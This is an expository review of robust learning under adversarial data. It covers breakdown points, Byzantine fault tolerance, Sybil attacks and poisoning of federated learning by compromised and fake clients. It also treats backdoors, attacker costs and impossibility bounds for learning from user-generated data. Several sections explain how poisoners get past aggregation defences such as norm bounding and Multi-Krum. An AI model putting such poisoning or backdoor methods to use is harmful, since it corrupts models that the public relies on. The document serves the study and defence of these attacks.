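# Cheap fake accounts and the assumption that attackers are a minority in robust machine learning

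## What robust learning assumes about attackers

Robust machine learning is the study of how to learn from data that is partly wrong, whether because of faulty sensors, careless typing, or people who deliberately submit false data. Most of the field's mathematical guarantees hold only if the bad data stays below a fixed share of the whole, usually one half. This is a mild assumption for laboratory measurements but a much stronger one for data from online platforms, where one person can open many accounts and each account counts as a participant.

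A *fake account* is an account that misrepresents who runs it, whether a program or a person operates it. An account on which a paid commentator poses as a retired nurse is fake, but a bot that posts forecasts under the name "weather bot" is not. In a *Sybil attack*, one actor uses many identities to gain the influence of many participants. *Poisoning* means changing what a model learns by supplying or altering its training data, or the updates that computers send in to train it. A poisoner may just want the model to perform badly, but *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) concentrates on attackers with a specific goal. Such an attacker might swap labels so that the model confuses two chosen categories, or plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small square in the top left corner of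 an image.

The *attacker fraction* is ε = f/N, where f is the number of participants (or data points) an attacker controls and N is the total, honest and fake. Nearly everything below is about how large ε can get before learning fails and what N counts.

### Ten honest ratings and some fake ones

Suppose ten people rate a film on a scale from 0 to 5, and their ratings are 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4. The mean and the median (the middle value once the ratings are in order) are both 4.0. Now an attacker opens some fake accounts and rates the film 0 from each.

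The site could take the mean of the ratings, or it could use a *robust aggregation rule*, which combines many contributions while limiting the effect of a bad minority. The median is one such rule. Another is the trimmed mean, which drops a set share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest. The version here drops the lowest fifth and the highest fifth, rounding down.

| Fake accounts | Attacker fraction | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
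|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 9% | 3.64 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 29% | 2.86 | 3.13 | 3.85 |
| 11 | 52% | 1.90 | 1.77 | 0.00 |

One fake account lowers the film's score by more than a third of a point under the mean, but barely changes it under the trimmed mean or the median. With four fakes, the trimmed mean starts to fall noticeably, because it drops only two ratings from each end and still counts two of the zeros. The median falls only slightly and still lies among the honest ratings.

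The median fails suddenly. Nine fakes bring it to 3.6, which is still a rating that an honest person gave, but ten bring it to 1.8 and eleven to 0. At that point the median does worse than the plain mean, which still partly reflects the ten honest ratings. The median resists fake accounts only while they are a minority, because it follows whichever group is larger.

The mean looks less fragile than it is here because no account can submit a rating below 0. If accounts could submit any number, a single fake rating of −40 would bring the mean of the eleven ratings to 0, and the attacker could move it to any other value by choosing a different number. Statisticians measure this fragility with the *breakdown point*, the attacker fraction at which an estimator can no longer guarantee any bounded error. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the version for finite samples, which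 is k/n, where n is the number of data points and k is the smallest number of them an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, k is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/n and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. For the median, k is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, so the breakdown point is about one half.

On a scale from 0 to 5, no estimate can be wrong by more than 5. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) points out that anyone who knows the possible range of the true value in advance can build an estimator that never breaks down in the formal sense. This does little to help the film site, because an attacker who shifts a rating by four points has still chosen the result, even though the error is bounded.

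### Why the limit is one half

There is a short argument that no rule, even one more sophisticated than the median, can withstand a majority of fakes, at least if it must give a single answer using only the data.

A sample in Davies and Gather's 2005 paper shows why robust learning assumes that attackers supply less than half of the data. It consists of 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and the same three numbers with a large amount λ added to each. An attacker could have supplied either the three large numbers or the three small ones. An algorithm receives the same six numbers in both cases, so it returns the same answer, but the correct answers are λ apart. The algorithm must therefore be wrong by at least λ/2 in one of the cases, and the attacker chooses λ. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use the same argument to explain why learning looks impossible when only half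 of the data is real. The fake data may be a shifted copy of the real data, and then nothing in the dataset shows which is which.

This suggests a better attack on the film's rating than submitting all zeros. Ten fake accounts could rate it 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, with the same spread as the honest ratings but three points lower. The site would then have two equally plausible groups of ratings, one favorable and one unfavorable.

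The formal result covers only estimators that are *translation equivariant*, which means that adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. Without some such requirement, a rule that always answers 4 would count as perfectly robust. The proof also requires the attacker's data to be an exact, shifted copy of honest data. Davies and Gather change one of the shifted numbers slightly, from 1.50 + λ to 1.51 + λ, and observe that one can then define equivariant estimators that survive, though these may seem artificial. The median fails either way. So an attacker needs enough accounts to reach one half, and to defeat every equivariant rule he also needs to know how honest accounts behave well enough to imitate a group of them.

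An attacker who controls less than half of the participants cannot make a full copy of the honest data, so if all the honest data sits together, the larger cluster must be the honest one. *Heterogeneity* is the degree to which honest participants' data differ from one another, and when it is high, an honest majority is no longer enough to show which data is honest. Suppose fourteen accounts rate a film, ten of them at 4 and four at 0, and the site knows that exactly four are fake. The zeros may be the fakes, in which case the honest mean is 4. Or four people may have hated the film and the fakes are among the accounts that rated it 4, in which case the honest mean is 2.4. Whatever number the site publishes will be off by at least 0.8 in one of these cases, even though only 29% of the accounts are fake.

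*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) proves a general bound on this pattern, but also reports that an honest majority is enough in the homogeneous case, where every honest user can supply plenty of data from the same distribution. One half is therefore a ceiling on the share of attackers that robust methods can tolerate, and how close a method gets to it depends on how much the honest participants agree.

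### From gross errors to hostile workers

The assumption that bad data are a minority is older than the worry about attackers. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed what people now call the contamination model, in which the data follow the distribution F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH. Most observations come from a normal distribution Φ, and a share ε comes from some unknown distribution H. Huber had gross errors in mind, such as misread instruments. His best estimator lies between the mean and the median. It treats small deviations as the mean does and large ones as the median does, and ε determines where it switches. The basic model assumes that the statistician knows ε before looking at the data. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) lists adversarial contamination among the modern perspectives on the field, after Huber's.

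Computer science arrived at a similar assumption from a different problem. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how a computer system can keep working when some of its components fail and send contradictory information to the others. They described the components as generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by exchanging messages, although some of them are traitors. Their solution again uses a majority vote or a median, but it requires more than a simple majority of loyal generals. If the sender fully controls what a message contains, agreement is possible only when more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

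The smallest case has a commander and two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander's order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which because he sees the same two messages in both cases. This is the two-world argument again, but it applies at a smaller share of traitors because a traitor can tell different generals different things, and there is no common pool of reports that everyone can trust. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the problem becomes solvable for any number of traitors. The loyal generals can then agree with one another, and obey the commander if he is loyal, but they still can't be sure that a signed report is true.

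Machine learning adopted the vocabulary when training began to spread across many computers. In *federated learning*, many devices, called clients, train one model using data that stays on each device. A central server sends out the current model. Each client adjusts it using its own data and sends back the adjusted model, or just the *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the model's parameters should change. The server combines what it receives and starts the next round. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe the original combining rule, FedAvg, as a mean weighted by how much data each client has, so it shares the mean's weakness. A robust aggregation rule replaces it to limit how far a few extreme gradients can move the result, as the median did for film ratings.

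The problem extends beyond federated systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues stress that ordinary centralised training also repeatedly averages vectors that reflect each user's data. They cite a proof that in certain simple settings, such as linear and logistic regression with personalised models, an attacker can achieve about as much by supplying false data as by sending false gradients. In those settings at least, an attacker who can only post and click is about as dangerous as one who can tamper with the training protocol.

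Krum is the best-known robust rule for gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, after showing that no linear combination of the updates, including the mean, can tolerate even one "Byzantine" worker, meaning one that can send anything. The natural alternative of choosing the update closest to all the others fails against two attackers who work together, as their short companion paper, *Brief Announcement*, explains. One attacker sends a very distant update, which drags the centre of the group away from the honest updates. The other sends an update at the new centre, which the rule then chooses.

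Krum avoids this by comparing each update only with its near neighbours. For each update, the server finds the N − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances. It then applies only the update with the smallest total. A distant decoy no longer helps, because it falls outside the neighbourhoods used in the totals. The proof requires N to be greater than 2f + 2, so Krum can tolerate 3 attackers among 10 workers and 48 among 100, and the tolerated share approaches one half as N grows. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest workers draw their data independently from the same source, and that the noise in their gradients is small compared with the gradient itself. These are homogeneity conditions of the kind discussed above.

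Krum takes the number of attackers, f, as an input, so an engineer has to choose it before any updates arrive, much as Huber's statistician had to choose an ε. If the true number is higher than f, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. This seems tolerable for a company that trains a model on a hundred machines in its own building, since it can form some idea of how many might fail. The Byzantine generals problem is similar, because the number of generals is fixed and Lamport and colleagues explicitly assume that whoever receives a message knows who sent it.

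### Accounts are not people

The assumption about senders fails on an open network. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research distinguished *entities*, the actors that really exist, from *identities*, the names they present to others. Systems that rely on redundancy, for example by storing a file in several places, need distinct identities to belong to distinct entities. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to vouch for this, one entity can always present several identities, except under assumptions about resources and coordination that he considered unrealistic for any large system.

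He starts from the observation that two strangers can directly prove they are separate participants only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, a system might require every newcomer to solve a computational puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. The system must also test everybody at the same moment. If it tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can solve a puzzle, register, and reuse the same computer to register again, without limit.

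Requiring existing members to vouch for new ones does not prevent fake accounts. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, a group of q attackers can admit as many invented members as it likes. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can get many identities accepted if members check applicants at different times. For example, if there are 1,000 honest members and each newcomer needs 10 of them to vouch for it, the attacker can show a different identity to each batch of ten and end up with 100 accepted identities.

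Douceur expressed the damage as a ratio. If a system tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities and each attacker can present g of them, the system tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. With φ at 10% and g at 10, that is 1% of the participants. (The ratio is an approximation that works for small φ. At φ = 50% and g = 10 an exact count gives one attacker for every ten honest people, or about 9%.)

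An online platform's central operator can supply the missing authority only if the operator, or someone it trusts, checks that different accounts belong to different people. Douceur noted that many systems rely on such a check without acknowledging it. For example, a storage network of the time identified its members partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that allocates those addresses. A proposed change to the address system, meant to improve users' privacy, would have undermined much of the network's protection against fake identities.

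In robust learning, f and N count accounts, not people. A theorem that holds for up to 49% attackers means 49% of whatever the system treats as a participant, regardless of how many people control them. If one person creates 1,000 accounts in a system with 1,000 honest users who have one account each, that person is about 0.1% of the people but controls 50% of the accounts.

It is easy to work out how many accounts an attacker needs. Let h be the number of honest accounts, each with the same weight as a fake one. Then N = f + h and ε = f/(f + h). Multiplying out gives f = εf + εh, and so

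f = εh/(1 − ε).

With 1,000 honest accounts, an attacker needs about 111 fakes to make up 10% of all accounts, 429 for 30%, 1,000 for 50% and 9,000 for 90%. The thresholds in the older theorems can also be converted to numbers of fakes. Krum's guarantee requires f < h − 2, where f is the number of fake accounts and h the number of honest ones, so it holds for at most 997 fakes. The Byzantine generals result requires more than two-thirds of participants to be honest, so it no longer applies once there are 500 fakes.

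For any target fraction ε, doubling the number of honest accounts h doubles the attacker's cost. The cost also rises steeply as ε increases. Once there are many fake accounts, deleting some of them helps less than it may seem to. If a platform removes half of the 9,000 accounts in the last case, the attacker fraction falls only from 90% to 82%. h includes only the honest accounts that contribute to the result under attack, which can be far fewer than the platform's membership, as with the film with ten ratings, where eleven fake accounts were enough.

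When each account has a price, f can be converted into a sum of money. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this sum is more than an attacker can afford. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warned in 2022 that the assumption of an attacking minority might soon fail, because generative AI was making fake accounts easier to create and run.

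## The view that attackers remain a small minority

Some researchers accept that robust learning fails against a majority of attackers but doubt that anyone could assemble one in a large real system. They have made this case in most detail for federated learning on phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) noted that designers of leading attacks had assumed control of up to 25% of clients, while designers of defences had allowed for up to 50%. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word. It has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

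### The price of a phone

An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, or $6.25 billion for 250 million, and break their software protections. He could also rent access to a botnet, a network of devices hacked without their owners' knowledge, or build one himself, for example by compromising a popular app.

Besides paying for the hacked phones, the attacker must keep them hidden from anti-malware software and Android's abuse checks, and may need engineers to figure out the app's learning code and keep up with changes to it. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team with these skills and this many phones could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing advertising fraud. They concede that an insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients. But that insider could probably also take over the server, in which case no aggregation rule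 would help.

They distinguish two kinds of attack by how much access each needs. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the data on a device, and the unmodified app computes an update from it. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and sends any update he likes. They consider up to 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. For Gboard, that means up to a million phones and up to 100,000, respectively.

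These ceilings come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from counts of hacked phones. At $25 each, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million, which a government could easily afford. So the lower ceiling partly reflects a judgement that nobody with the money would want to spend it this way.

### What small attacks achieve

To find out how much damage such attackers could do, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federated learning on three public datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, which they divided among 34,000 clients. CIFAR10 contains small photographs in ten categories (1,000 clients), and Purchase contains shopping records (5,000 clients). In each round the server picked 25 or 50 clients at random. The attacks, which included new and stronger ones, aimed to lower the model's accuracy in general, not to plant a backdoor. With plain averaging, they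 report the following accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Blanchard and colleagues proved that averaging can't tolerate even one Byzantine worker, but their worker takes part in every round. Among 34,000 clients, 0.01% is three or four attackers. If the server picks 50 clients per round, it picks an attacker about once in 200 rounds. That is two or three times in a training run of 500 rounds, which leaves the honest clients the remaining rounds to repair the damage.

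Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice, but their own numbers make this doubtful. Model poisoning lowers accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points, and they describe a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a commercial service. Their FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent. The table above follows their introduction, but their results section reports a loss of about 2 points from model poisoning and 5 from data poisoning, starting from 82.3%, so the two versions differ on which attack is worse.

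Random selection also protects less as rounds get larger. Production systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, and if 0.01% of clients are attackers, about 39% of rounds that size will include at least one. In the simulations, larger rounds also made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging.

### Simple defences

The case for safety is stronger when the server uses a simple defence such as *norm bounding*, which Shejwalkar and colleagues favour. The norm of an update g, written ‖g‖, is its length as a vector. The server sets a threshold τ and multiplies any update longer than τ by τ/‖g‖, which shortens it to length τ without changing its direction. It leaves shorter updates unchanged and then averages all the updates.

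Suppose 50 clients take part in a round, τ is 2, and one attacker sends an update of length 1,000. That update shifts the result by 20 under plain averaging, but by 0.04 after norm bounding. More generally, if a fraction ε of the clients in a round are attackers, their combined contribution to the average has length at most ετ. A single attacker can therefore no longer ruin the model by sending a huge update. But norm bounding doesn't stop an attacker from gaining influence by controlling more clients, because the limit grows in proportion to ε.

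With norm bounding, attackers who made up 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, even though 1% is ten times the realistic maximum for data poisoning and a hundred times that for model poisoning. The trimmed mean, applied separately to each number in the update, did about as well. So did Multi-Krum, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then averages them. In a longer, 5,000-round test with 0.1% of clients poisoning the model, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

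Norm bounding also takes much less computation than Multi-Krum, because the server only has to measure each update instead of comparing every pair. More seriously, the original Krum loses accuracy even without an attack, because it keeps only one update per round. On CIFAR10, with clients whose data differed, it reached only 46.9% accuracy without an attack, compared with 86.6% for both averaging and norm bounding.

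Another simple defence is to limit how much data each client can contribute. In the tests described so far, each data poisoner had 20,000 or 50,000 false examples, while an average honest client had about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR10. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average a realistic maximum. On these two datasets, attackers with even 1,000 times the average did negligible harm when they were at most 1% of clients, including under plain averaging. But the server can't see the clients' data, so the app on the device would presumably have to enforce the limit. This would constrain attackers who only change their data, but not those who have replaced the app's code.

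The minority assumption is safest when the participants are organisations. Banks or hospitals that train a model together usually number no more than a hundred, sign contracts and run professionally maintained systems. To poison the model directly, an attacker would have to break into one of these institutions and stay there throughout training. In the simulations, false data from a small share of the institutions' customers or patients also had no effect, even with plain averaging.

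### Fake clients

All these prices are for devices, but a server receives messages from programs, and a program can send messages as if it were running on a phone that doesn't exist. A *compromised client* is a real user's device that an attacker has taken over. A *fake client*, the federated equivalent of a fake account, is one that the attacker has added to the system without having to break into anyone's phone.

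In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) designed the first model poisoning attack that uses only fake clients. They observe that free software can emulate many Android phones on one computer, and that the attacker fully controls each emulated phone, but fake clients have no real data. They assume the attacker knows only the models that the server sends to participants during training.

Even so, the attack did considerable damage in simulations with 1,000 honest clients. Under plain averaging, ten fakes were enough to reduce the model to random guessing. With the trimmed mean, 100 fakes lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32 points and 250 lowered it by 49, although the server knew exactly how many fakes there were and trimmed accordingly. (These are 9% and 20% of all clients. Cao and Gong call them 10% and 25% because they divide by the number of honest clients.) Combining norm bounding with the trimmed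 mean didn't solve the problem. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, accuracy was 85% without an attack or a bound, but under attack it was at most 68%, whatever the threshold. Picking only 1% of clients per round made little difference, because random selection protects a model only when attackers are rare.

Cao and Gong also dispute the 2021 findings about compromised clients. They argue that security concerns the worst case, and that a single attacker can still ruin the model if the server happens to pick it near the end of training. Shejwalkar and colleagues would not have detected this, because they recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. This measure is reasonable if the operator tests every version and keeps the best one, but it hides the damage if the operator releases the last one.

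*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) places fake and compromised clients at opposite ends of a spectrum, with a hybrid attacker in between who takes over a few real devices and uses their data to make many fake clients more effective. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on FEMNIST with 3,400 original clients. The numbers of fakes come from the formula f = εh/(1 − ε). In the hybrid case, four of the original clients are compromised and there are slightly fewer fakes than the formula gives. In the last column, the attacker uses no fakes and has taken over the stated share of the original clients.

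| Attacker fraction | Fake clients | Norm bounding, fakes only | Multi-Krum, fakes only | Multi-Krum, hybrid | Norm bounding, compromised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 179 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 378 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 850 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| 30% | 1,458 | 17.0 | 1.9 | 25.2 | 34.6 |

A fake client does less harm than a compromised one, as expected, because it has no real data. Multi-Krum stops plain fake clients almost completely, but four real devices are enough to undo most of that protection. The server also knew the exact number of attackers in each round, which helped Multi-Krum.

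Norm bounding, which limits the length of each client's update to a threshold τ, still lets fakes through. Late in training, as the model improves, honest updates become shorter than τ while attackers keep theirs at the maximum length, so 10% of the clients can have much more than 10% of the influence. A lower threshold helps, but it also holds back honest clients. On CIFAR10, lowering τ from 2.0 to 0.5 reduced the accuracy lost to 10% fakes from 58 points to 26, but it also reduced accuracy without an attack from 83.7% to 78.9%. The losses from fakes are far larger than those on FEMNIST, so results from one dataset are a poor guide to another.

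Mozaffari and colleagues put the cost of the 850 fakes at $850, and that of taking over 680 clients, also 20%, at $68,000. They assumed the prices behind these figures rather than measuring them. In their model, an attacker rents hacked devices for $1 each. Only 1% of those devices have the target app, so he must rent a hundred to get one compromised client. For a fake client, he can rent any device and install the app himself. The $850 is a hypothetical price for 850 rented devices, not for 850 accounts or emulated phones, and the hundredfold difference in cost per client follows from the assumed 1%.

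Whatever the true price of a fake account, the total cost of an attack depends heavily on the size of the system. To make up 20% of the clients in a system with a billion honest ones, an attacker would need 250 million fakes, which would cost $250 million at $1 each. Federated systems on personal devices range from a few thousand clients to billions, and the smallest are not protected by such a high cost.

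### Checking that a device is real

Defenders of the minority assumption reply that large systems don't admit fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems have adequate protection against Sybil attacks. They argue that if an adversary can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. *Attestation* checks that a program is running on a genuine, unmodified device, and in 2021 Android offered it to app developers through its SafetyNet service. If the check works, emulated phones fail it, so the attacker again has to buy, rent or hack real devices, and the argument about the price of a phone applies.

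This is a good argument for Gboard, but there is little evidence for it. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that nobody can add fake clients on a large scale to systems like Gboard or Apple's Siri, but they cite the 2021 paper, which assumes the protection without testing it. Neither paper measures how often attestation stops a fake client.

Mozaffari and colleagues do expect fake clients in other settings, such as apps that rely on insecure federated learning platforms, or a social network whose users' data a company uses to train a model. On a social network, an attacker may need only accounts, which can be much cheaper than phones. The 2021 argument therefore doesn't apply to social networks unless something makes an account about as hard to get as a device.

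### Later evaluations

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, largely support the 2021 findings for compromised clients. They retested established attacks on images, text and tables under more realistic conditions, including random client selection and devices that differ in speed and connection quality. The results became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong either lost their effect or clearly damaged the model's ordinary performance, which makes a backdoor harder to hide.

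They also criticise earlier researchers for assuming that a fixed number of attackers take part in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker needs to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four in a given round. They add that the chance of the server picking a given client five times in a row is only 1 in 100,000. That is correct, but an attacker with many clients doesn't need the same one picked each time. If he controls 20 of the 100, the chance that at least one of them takes part in each of five consecutive rounds is about 61%.

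Like Shejwalkar and colleagues, Chen and colleagues justify small attacker fractions by the cost of running a botnet, and their threat model concerns compromised clients. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how many fake clients an attacker could add.

Research on defences has a different weakness, which is that the tests are often easy to pass. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers that propose or study defences. About 30% tested them only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which models are naturally hard to poison, and 40% used simplistic attacks. Many defences may therefore be weaker than they look. Khan and colleagues themselves set the attacker fraction at 20% by default, to make results comparable with earlier work. That is 2,000 times the 0.01% that two of them had called the realistic maximum for model poisoning in 2021.

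Simple defences also help only if someone turns them on. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only rule real applications used. Of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues compare, 11 have no listed defence against poisoning. The 2021 results for plain averaging apply to a system built on one of those 11 without further protection. In those results, attackers controlling 0.01% of clients could lower accuracy by as much as ten points.

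## The view that the minority assumption is failing

The price of a phone does not protect a platform that trains models on its users' posts, because taking part requires only an account. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are concerned with models trained on such data, including chatbots and recommendation algorithms. They argue that when honest users differ enough from one another, even a small minority of attackers limits how accurate any learning method can be. They also expect that attackers may not remain a minority, because generative AI makes fake accounts easier to create and run.

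The forecast has much less support than the mathematics. They make it in two sentences of their paper, revised in 2023, and do not estimate the attacker fraction on any platform. Their only figure for fake accounts is the 6 billion that Facebook removed in 2019, which is not the share of accounts that were fake at any moment. The mathematics matters even if the forecast is wrong, because it concerns the harm attackers can do when the attacker fraction is 10% or 30%.

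### Training data from strangers

El-Mhamdi and colleagues begin with the sources of training data. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words. All the world's books, at about 100 million titles of 100,000 words each, come to 10 trillion. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about 1,000 trillion words in a decade, a hundred times as many as all the books contain. Developers who want more text therefore turn to what people write online. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for Google's Pathways Language Model, while books made up 13% and Wikipedia 4%.

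These models are also very large. A model's *dimension*, d, is its number of parameters, and each user's influence on training is a vector with d entries. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the most accurate models so far have been big enough to memorise much of their training data, so shrinking a model to make it safer lowers its accuracy.

Users also disagree. If a model has to complete "vaccines are" or "the greatest tennis player of all time is", different people will supply different endings, and more data from each person won't make them agree. Even people with identical habits look different when each supplies only a little data. The average of m examples from one user typically lies about σ√(d/m) from the true value, where d is the number of entries in the average and σ is the noise in each entry. That distance is large when d is in the billions.

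Fake accounts are harder to detect when real people disagree with each other. An account that labels photographs of cats as dogs stands out because most people label them correctly, but an account that gives an unusual opinion looks like a real person who holds it. This is why El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard heterogeneity as the main obstacle to secure learning.

### A limit on every estimator

Training repeatedly averages one vector per user, so one can study its robustness by asking how well any method can estimate the mean of the honest users' vectors. Suppose no vector is longer than Δ. The method is given the number of attackers, f, among the N users, but not their identities.

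Now choose any direction and let u be a vector of length 1 that points that way. Suppose N − f users send −Δu and the other f send +Δu, at the opposite edge of the ball. The f users at +Δu may be the attackers, in which case the honest mean is −Δu. Or those f users may be honest and the attackers may be hiding in the larger group. The honest users are then N − 2f users at −Δu and f users at +Δu, and their mean is

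−Δu + (2f/(N − f))Δu.

The two possible means are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. The method receives the same vectors in both cases, so it gives the same answer. That answer cannot be closer than half this distance to both means, so the error is fΔ/(N − f) or more in at least one case.

The theorem itself makes the slightly weaker claim that no method can guarantee an error of fΔ/((N − f)√2) or less. According to a footnote, the proof supports a bound almost √2 times larger, which is close to fΔ/(N − f). For the film with fourteen ratings, ten of them 4 and four of them 0, every rating lies within 2 of the midpoint, so Δ is 2 and fΔ/(N − f) is 4 × 2/10, or 0.8, the same unavoidable error as before.

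The table shows the bounds as fractions of Δ. The last column shows the largest error plain averaging can make if the attackers' vectors must also stay inside the ball.

| Attacker fraction | Theorem | Bound from its proof | Plain average, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column follows from a short calculation. Attackers shift the plain average by ε times the distance between their mean and the honest mean. Both means lie in the ball, so they are at most 2Δ apart and the error is at most 2εΔ. This is at most twice the unavoidable error, so once a server has forced every vector into the ball by norm bounding, no other rule can reduce the worst-case error by more than half.

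No level of attackers is safe in this setting. The error grows steadily with the fraction of attackers, ε, until at one half no method can do better than ignore the data and answer with the centre of the ball.

### One attacker in a thousand

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model of 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand. They write that the squared distance between the estimated mean and the honest mean cannot be reduced below 10⁶.

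This squared error of 10⁶ is less alarming than it looks. They assume that Δ is about √d, which is reasonable if each entry of a vector is about 1 in size. For a model with a trillion parameters, Δ is then 10⁶ and Δ² is 10¹². The error before squaring is 1,000, or about 0.1% of the radius (0.07% with the constant in the theorem as stated). If the attacker spreads this shift evenly over all the entries, each one changes by about 0.001. As a share of the radius, the bound is the same whatever the number of parameters.

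A small shift may still do harm. Training takes many steps, and an attacker can push in the same direction at each one. A backdoor also only needs to change the model's behaviour when the trigger appears. The theorem covers neither case, because it limits only the accuracy of a single average. It doesn't relate the size of a shift to its effect on the trained model, and two shifts of the same size can have very different effects.

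The theorem also describes the worst arrangement of users, with two camps at opposite edges of the ball, and real gradients may be arranged very differently. El-Mhamdi and colleagues connect the theorem to machine learning in general by pointing out that averaging is a learning problem, because the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the users' vectors. A method that was secure for every learning problem would therefore have to average securely, so the theorem rules out such a method. A particular problem, such as predicting the next word, could still be easier than the worst one.

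*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) provides further evidence that a model's size matters. Its experiments show that reducing the number of parameters helps protect a model when some of its training data is poisoned. The usual advice to add parameters as the dataset grows rests on the assumption that all the data is honest.

### How guarantees weaken before one half

Δ is a crude measure of disagreement, because one extreme user can determine it. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use the variance of the honest vectors instead, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. They call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, whichever N − f participants turn out to be honest,

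(distance from the rule's answer to the honest mean)² ≤ κ × (honest variance).

A smaller κ means a better guarantee, and they prove that no rule can have a κ below f/(N − 2f).

The fourteen film ratings show why. If the ten people who rated the film 4 are the honest ones, the honest variance is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly 4. But the honest ratings may instead be six of the 4s and all four 0s, with a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 3.84. The result is then off by 1.6, for a squared error of 2.56. This is 2/3 of the variance, which matches f/(N − 2f) = 4/6.

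The table shows how quickly this floor rises. The third column, the square root of the second, gives the corresponding error in standard deviations of the honest data. The last two columns give the range that must contain the best possible κ for two well-known rules when N is large.

| Attacker fraction | Lowest κ for any rule | Error in standard deviations | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
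| 10% | 0.125 | 0.35 | 1.25 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 2.5 to 10.2 | 3.0 to 7.8 |
| 45% | 4.5 | 2.1 | 10 to 32 | 4.5 to 32 |

Raising the share of attackers from 30% to 45% multiplies the lowest possible κ by six, and this minimum grows without limit as the share approaches one half. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) derives the formulas used to calculate the ranges in the table. It also gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after the rule was introduced. Engineers had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum without such a proof. The version in the table averages the N − f updates that lie closest to their neighbours. At 30% attackers, the ranges for the two rules overlap, so the formulas don't show which has the better worst case.

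In practice, aggregation rules can fail when attackers make up well under half of the workers. Allouah and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them attackers (24%), and gave each honest worker a very different mix of digits. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. Under the most damaging of five attacks, Krum reached 10%, no better than random guessing among ten digits. The median reached 19% and the trimmed mean 27%. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, reached 58%.

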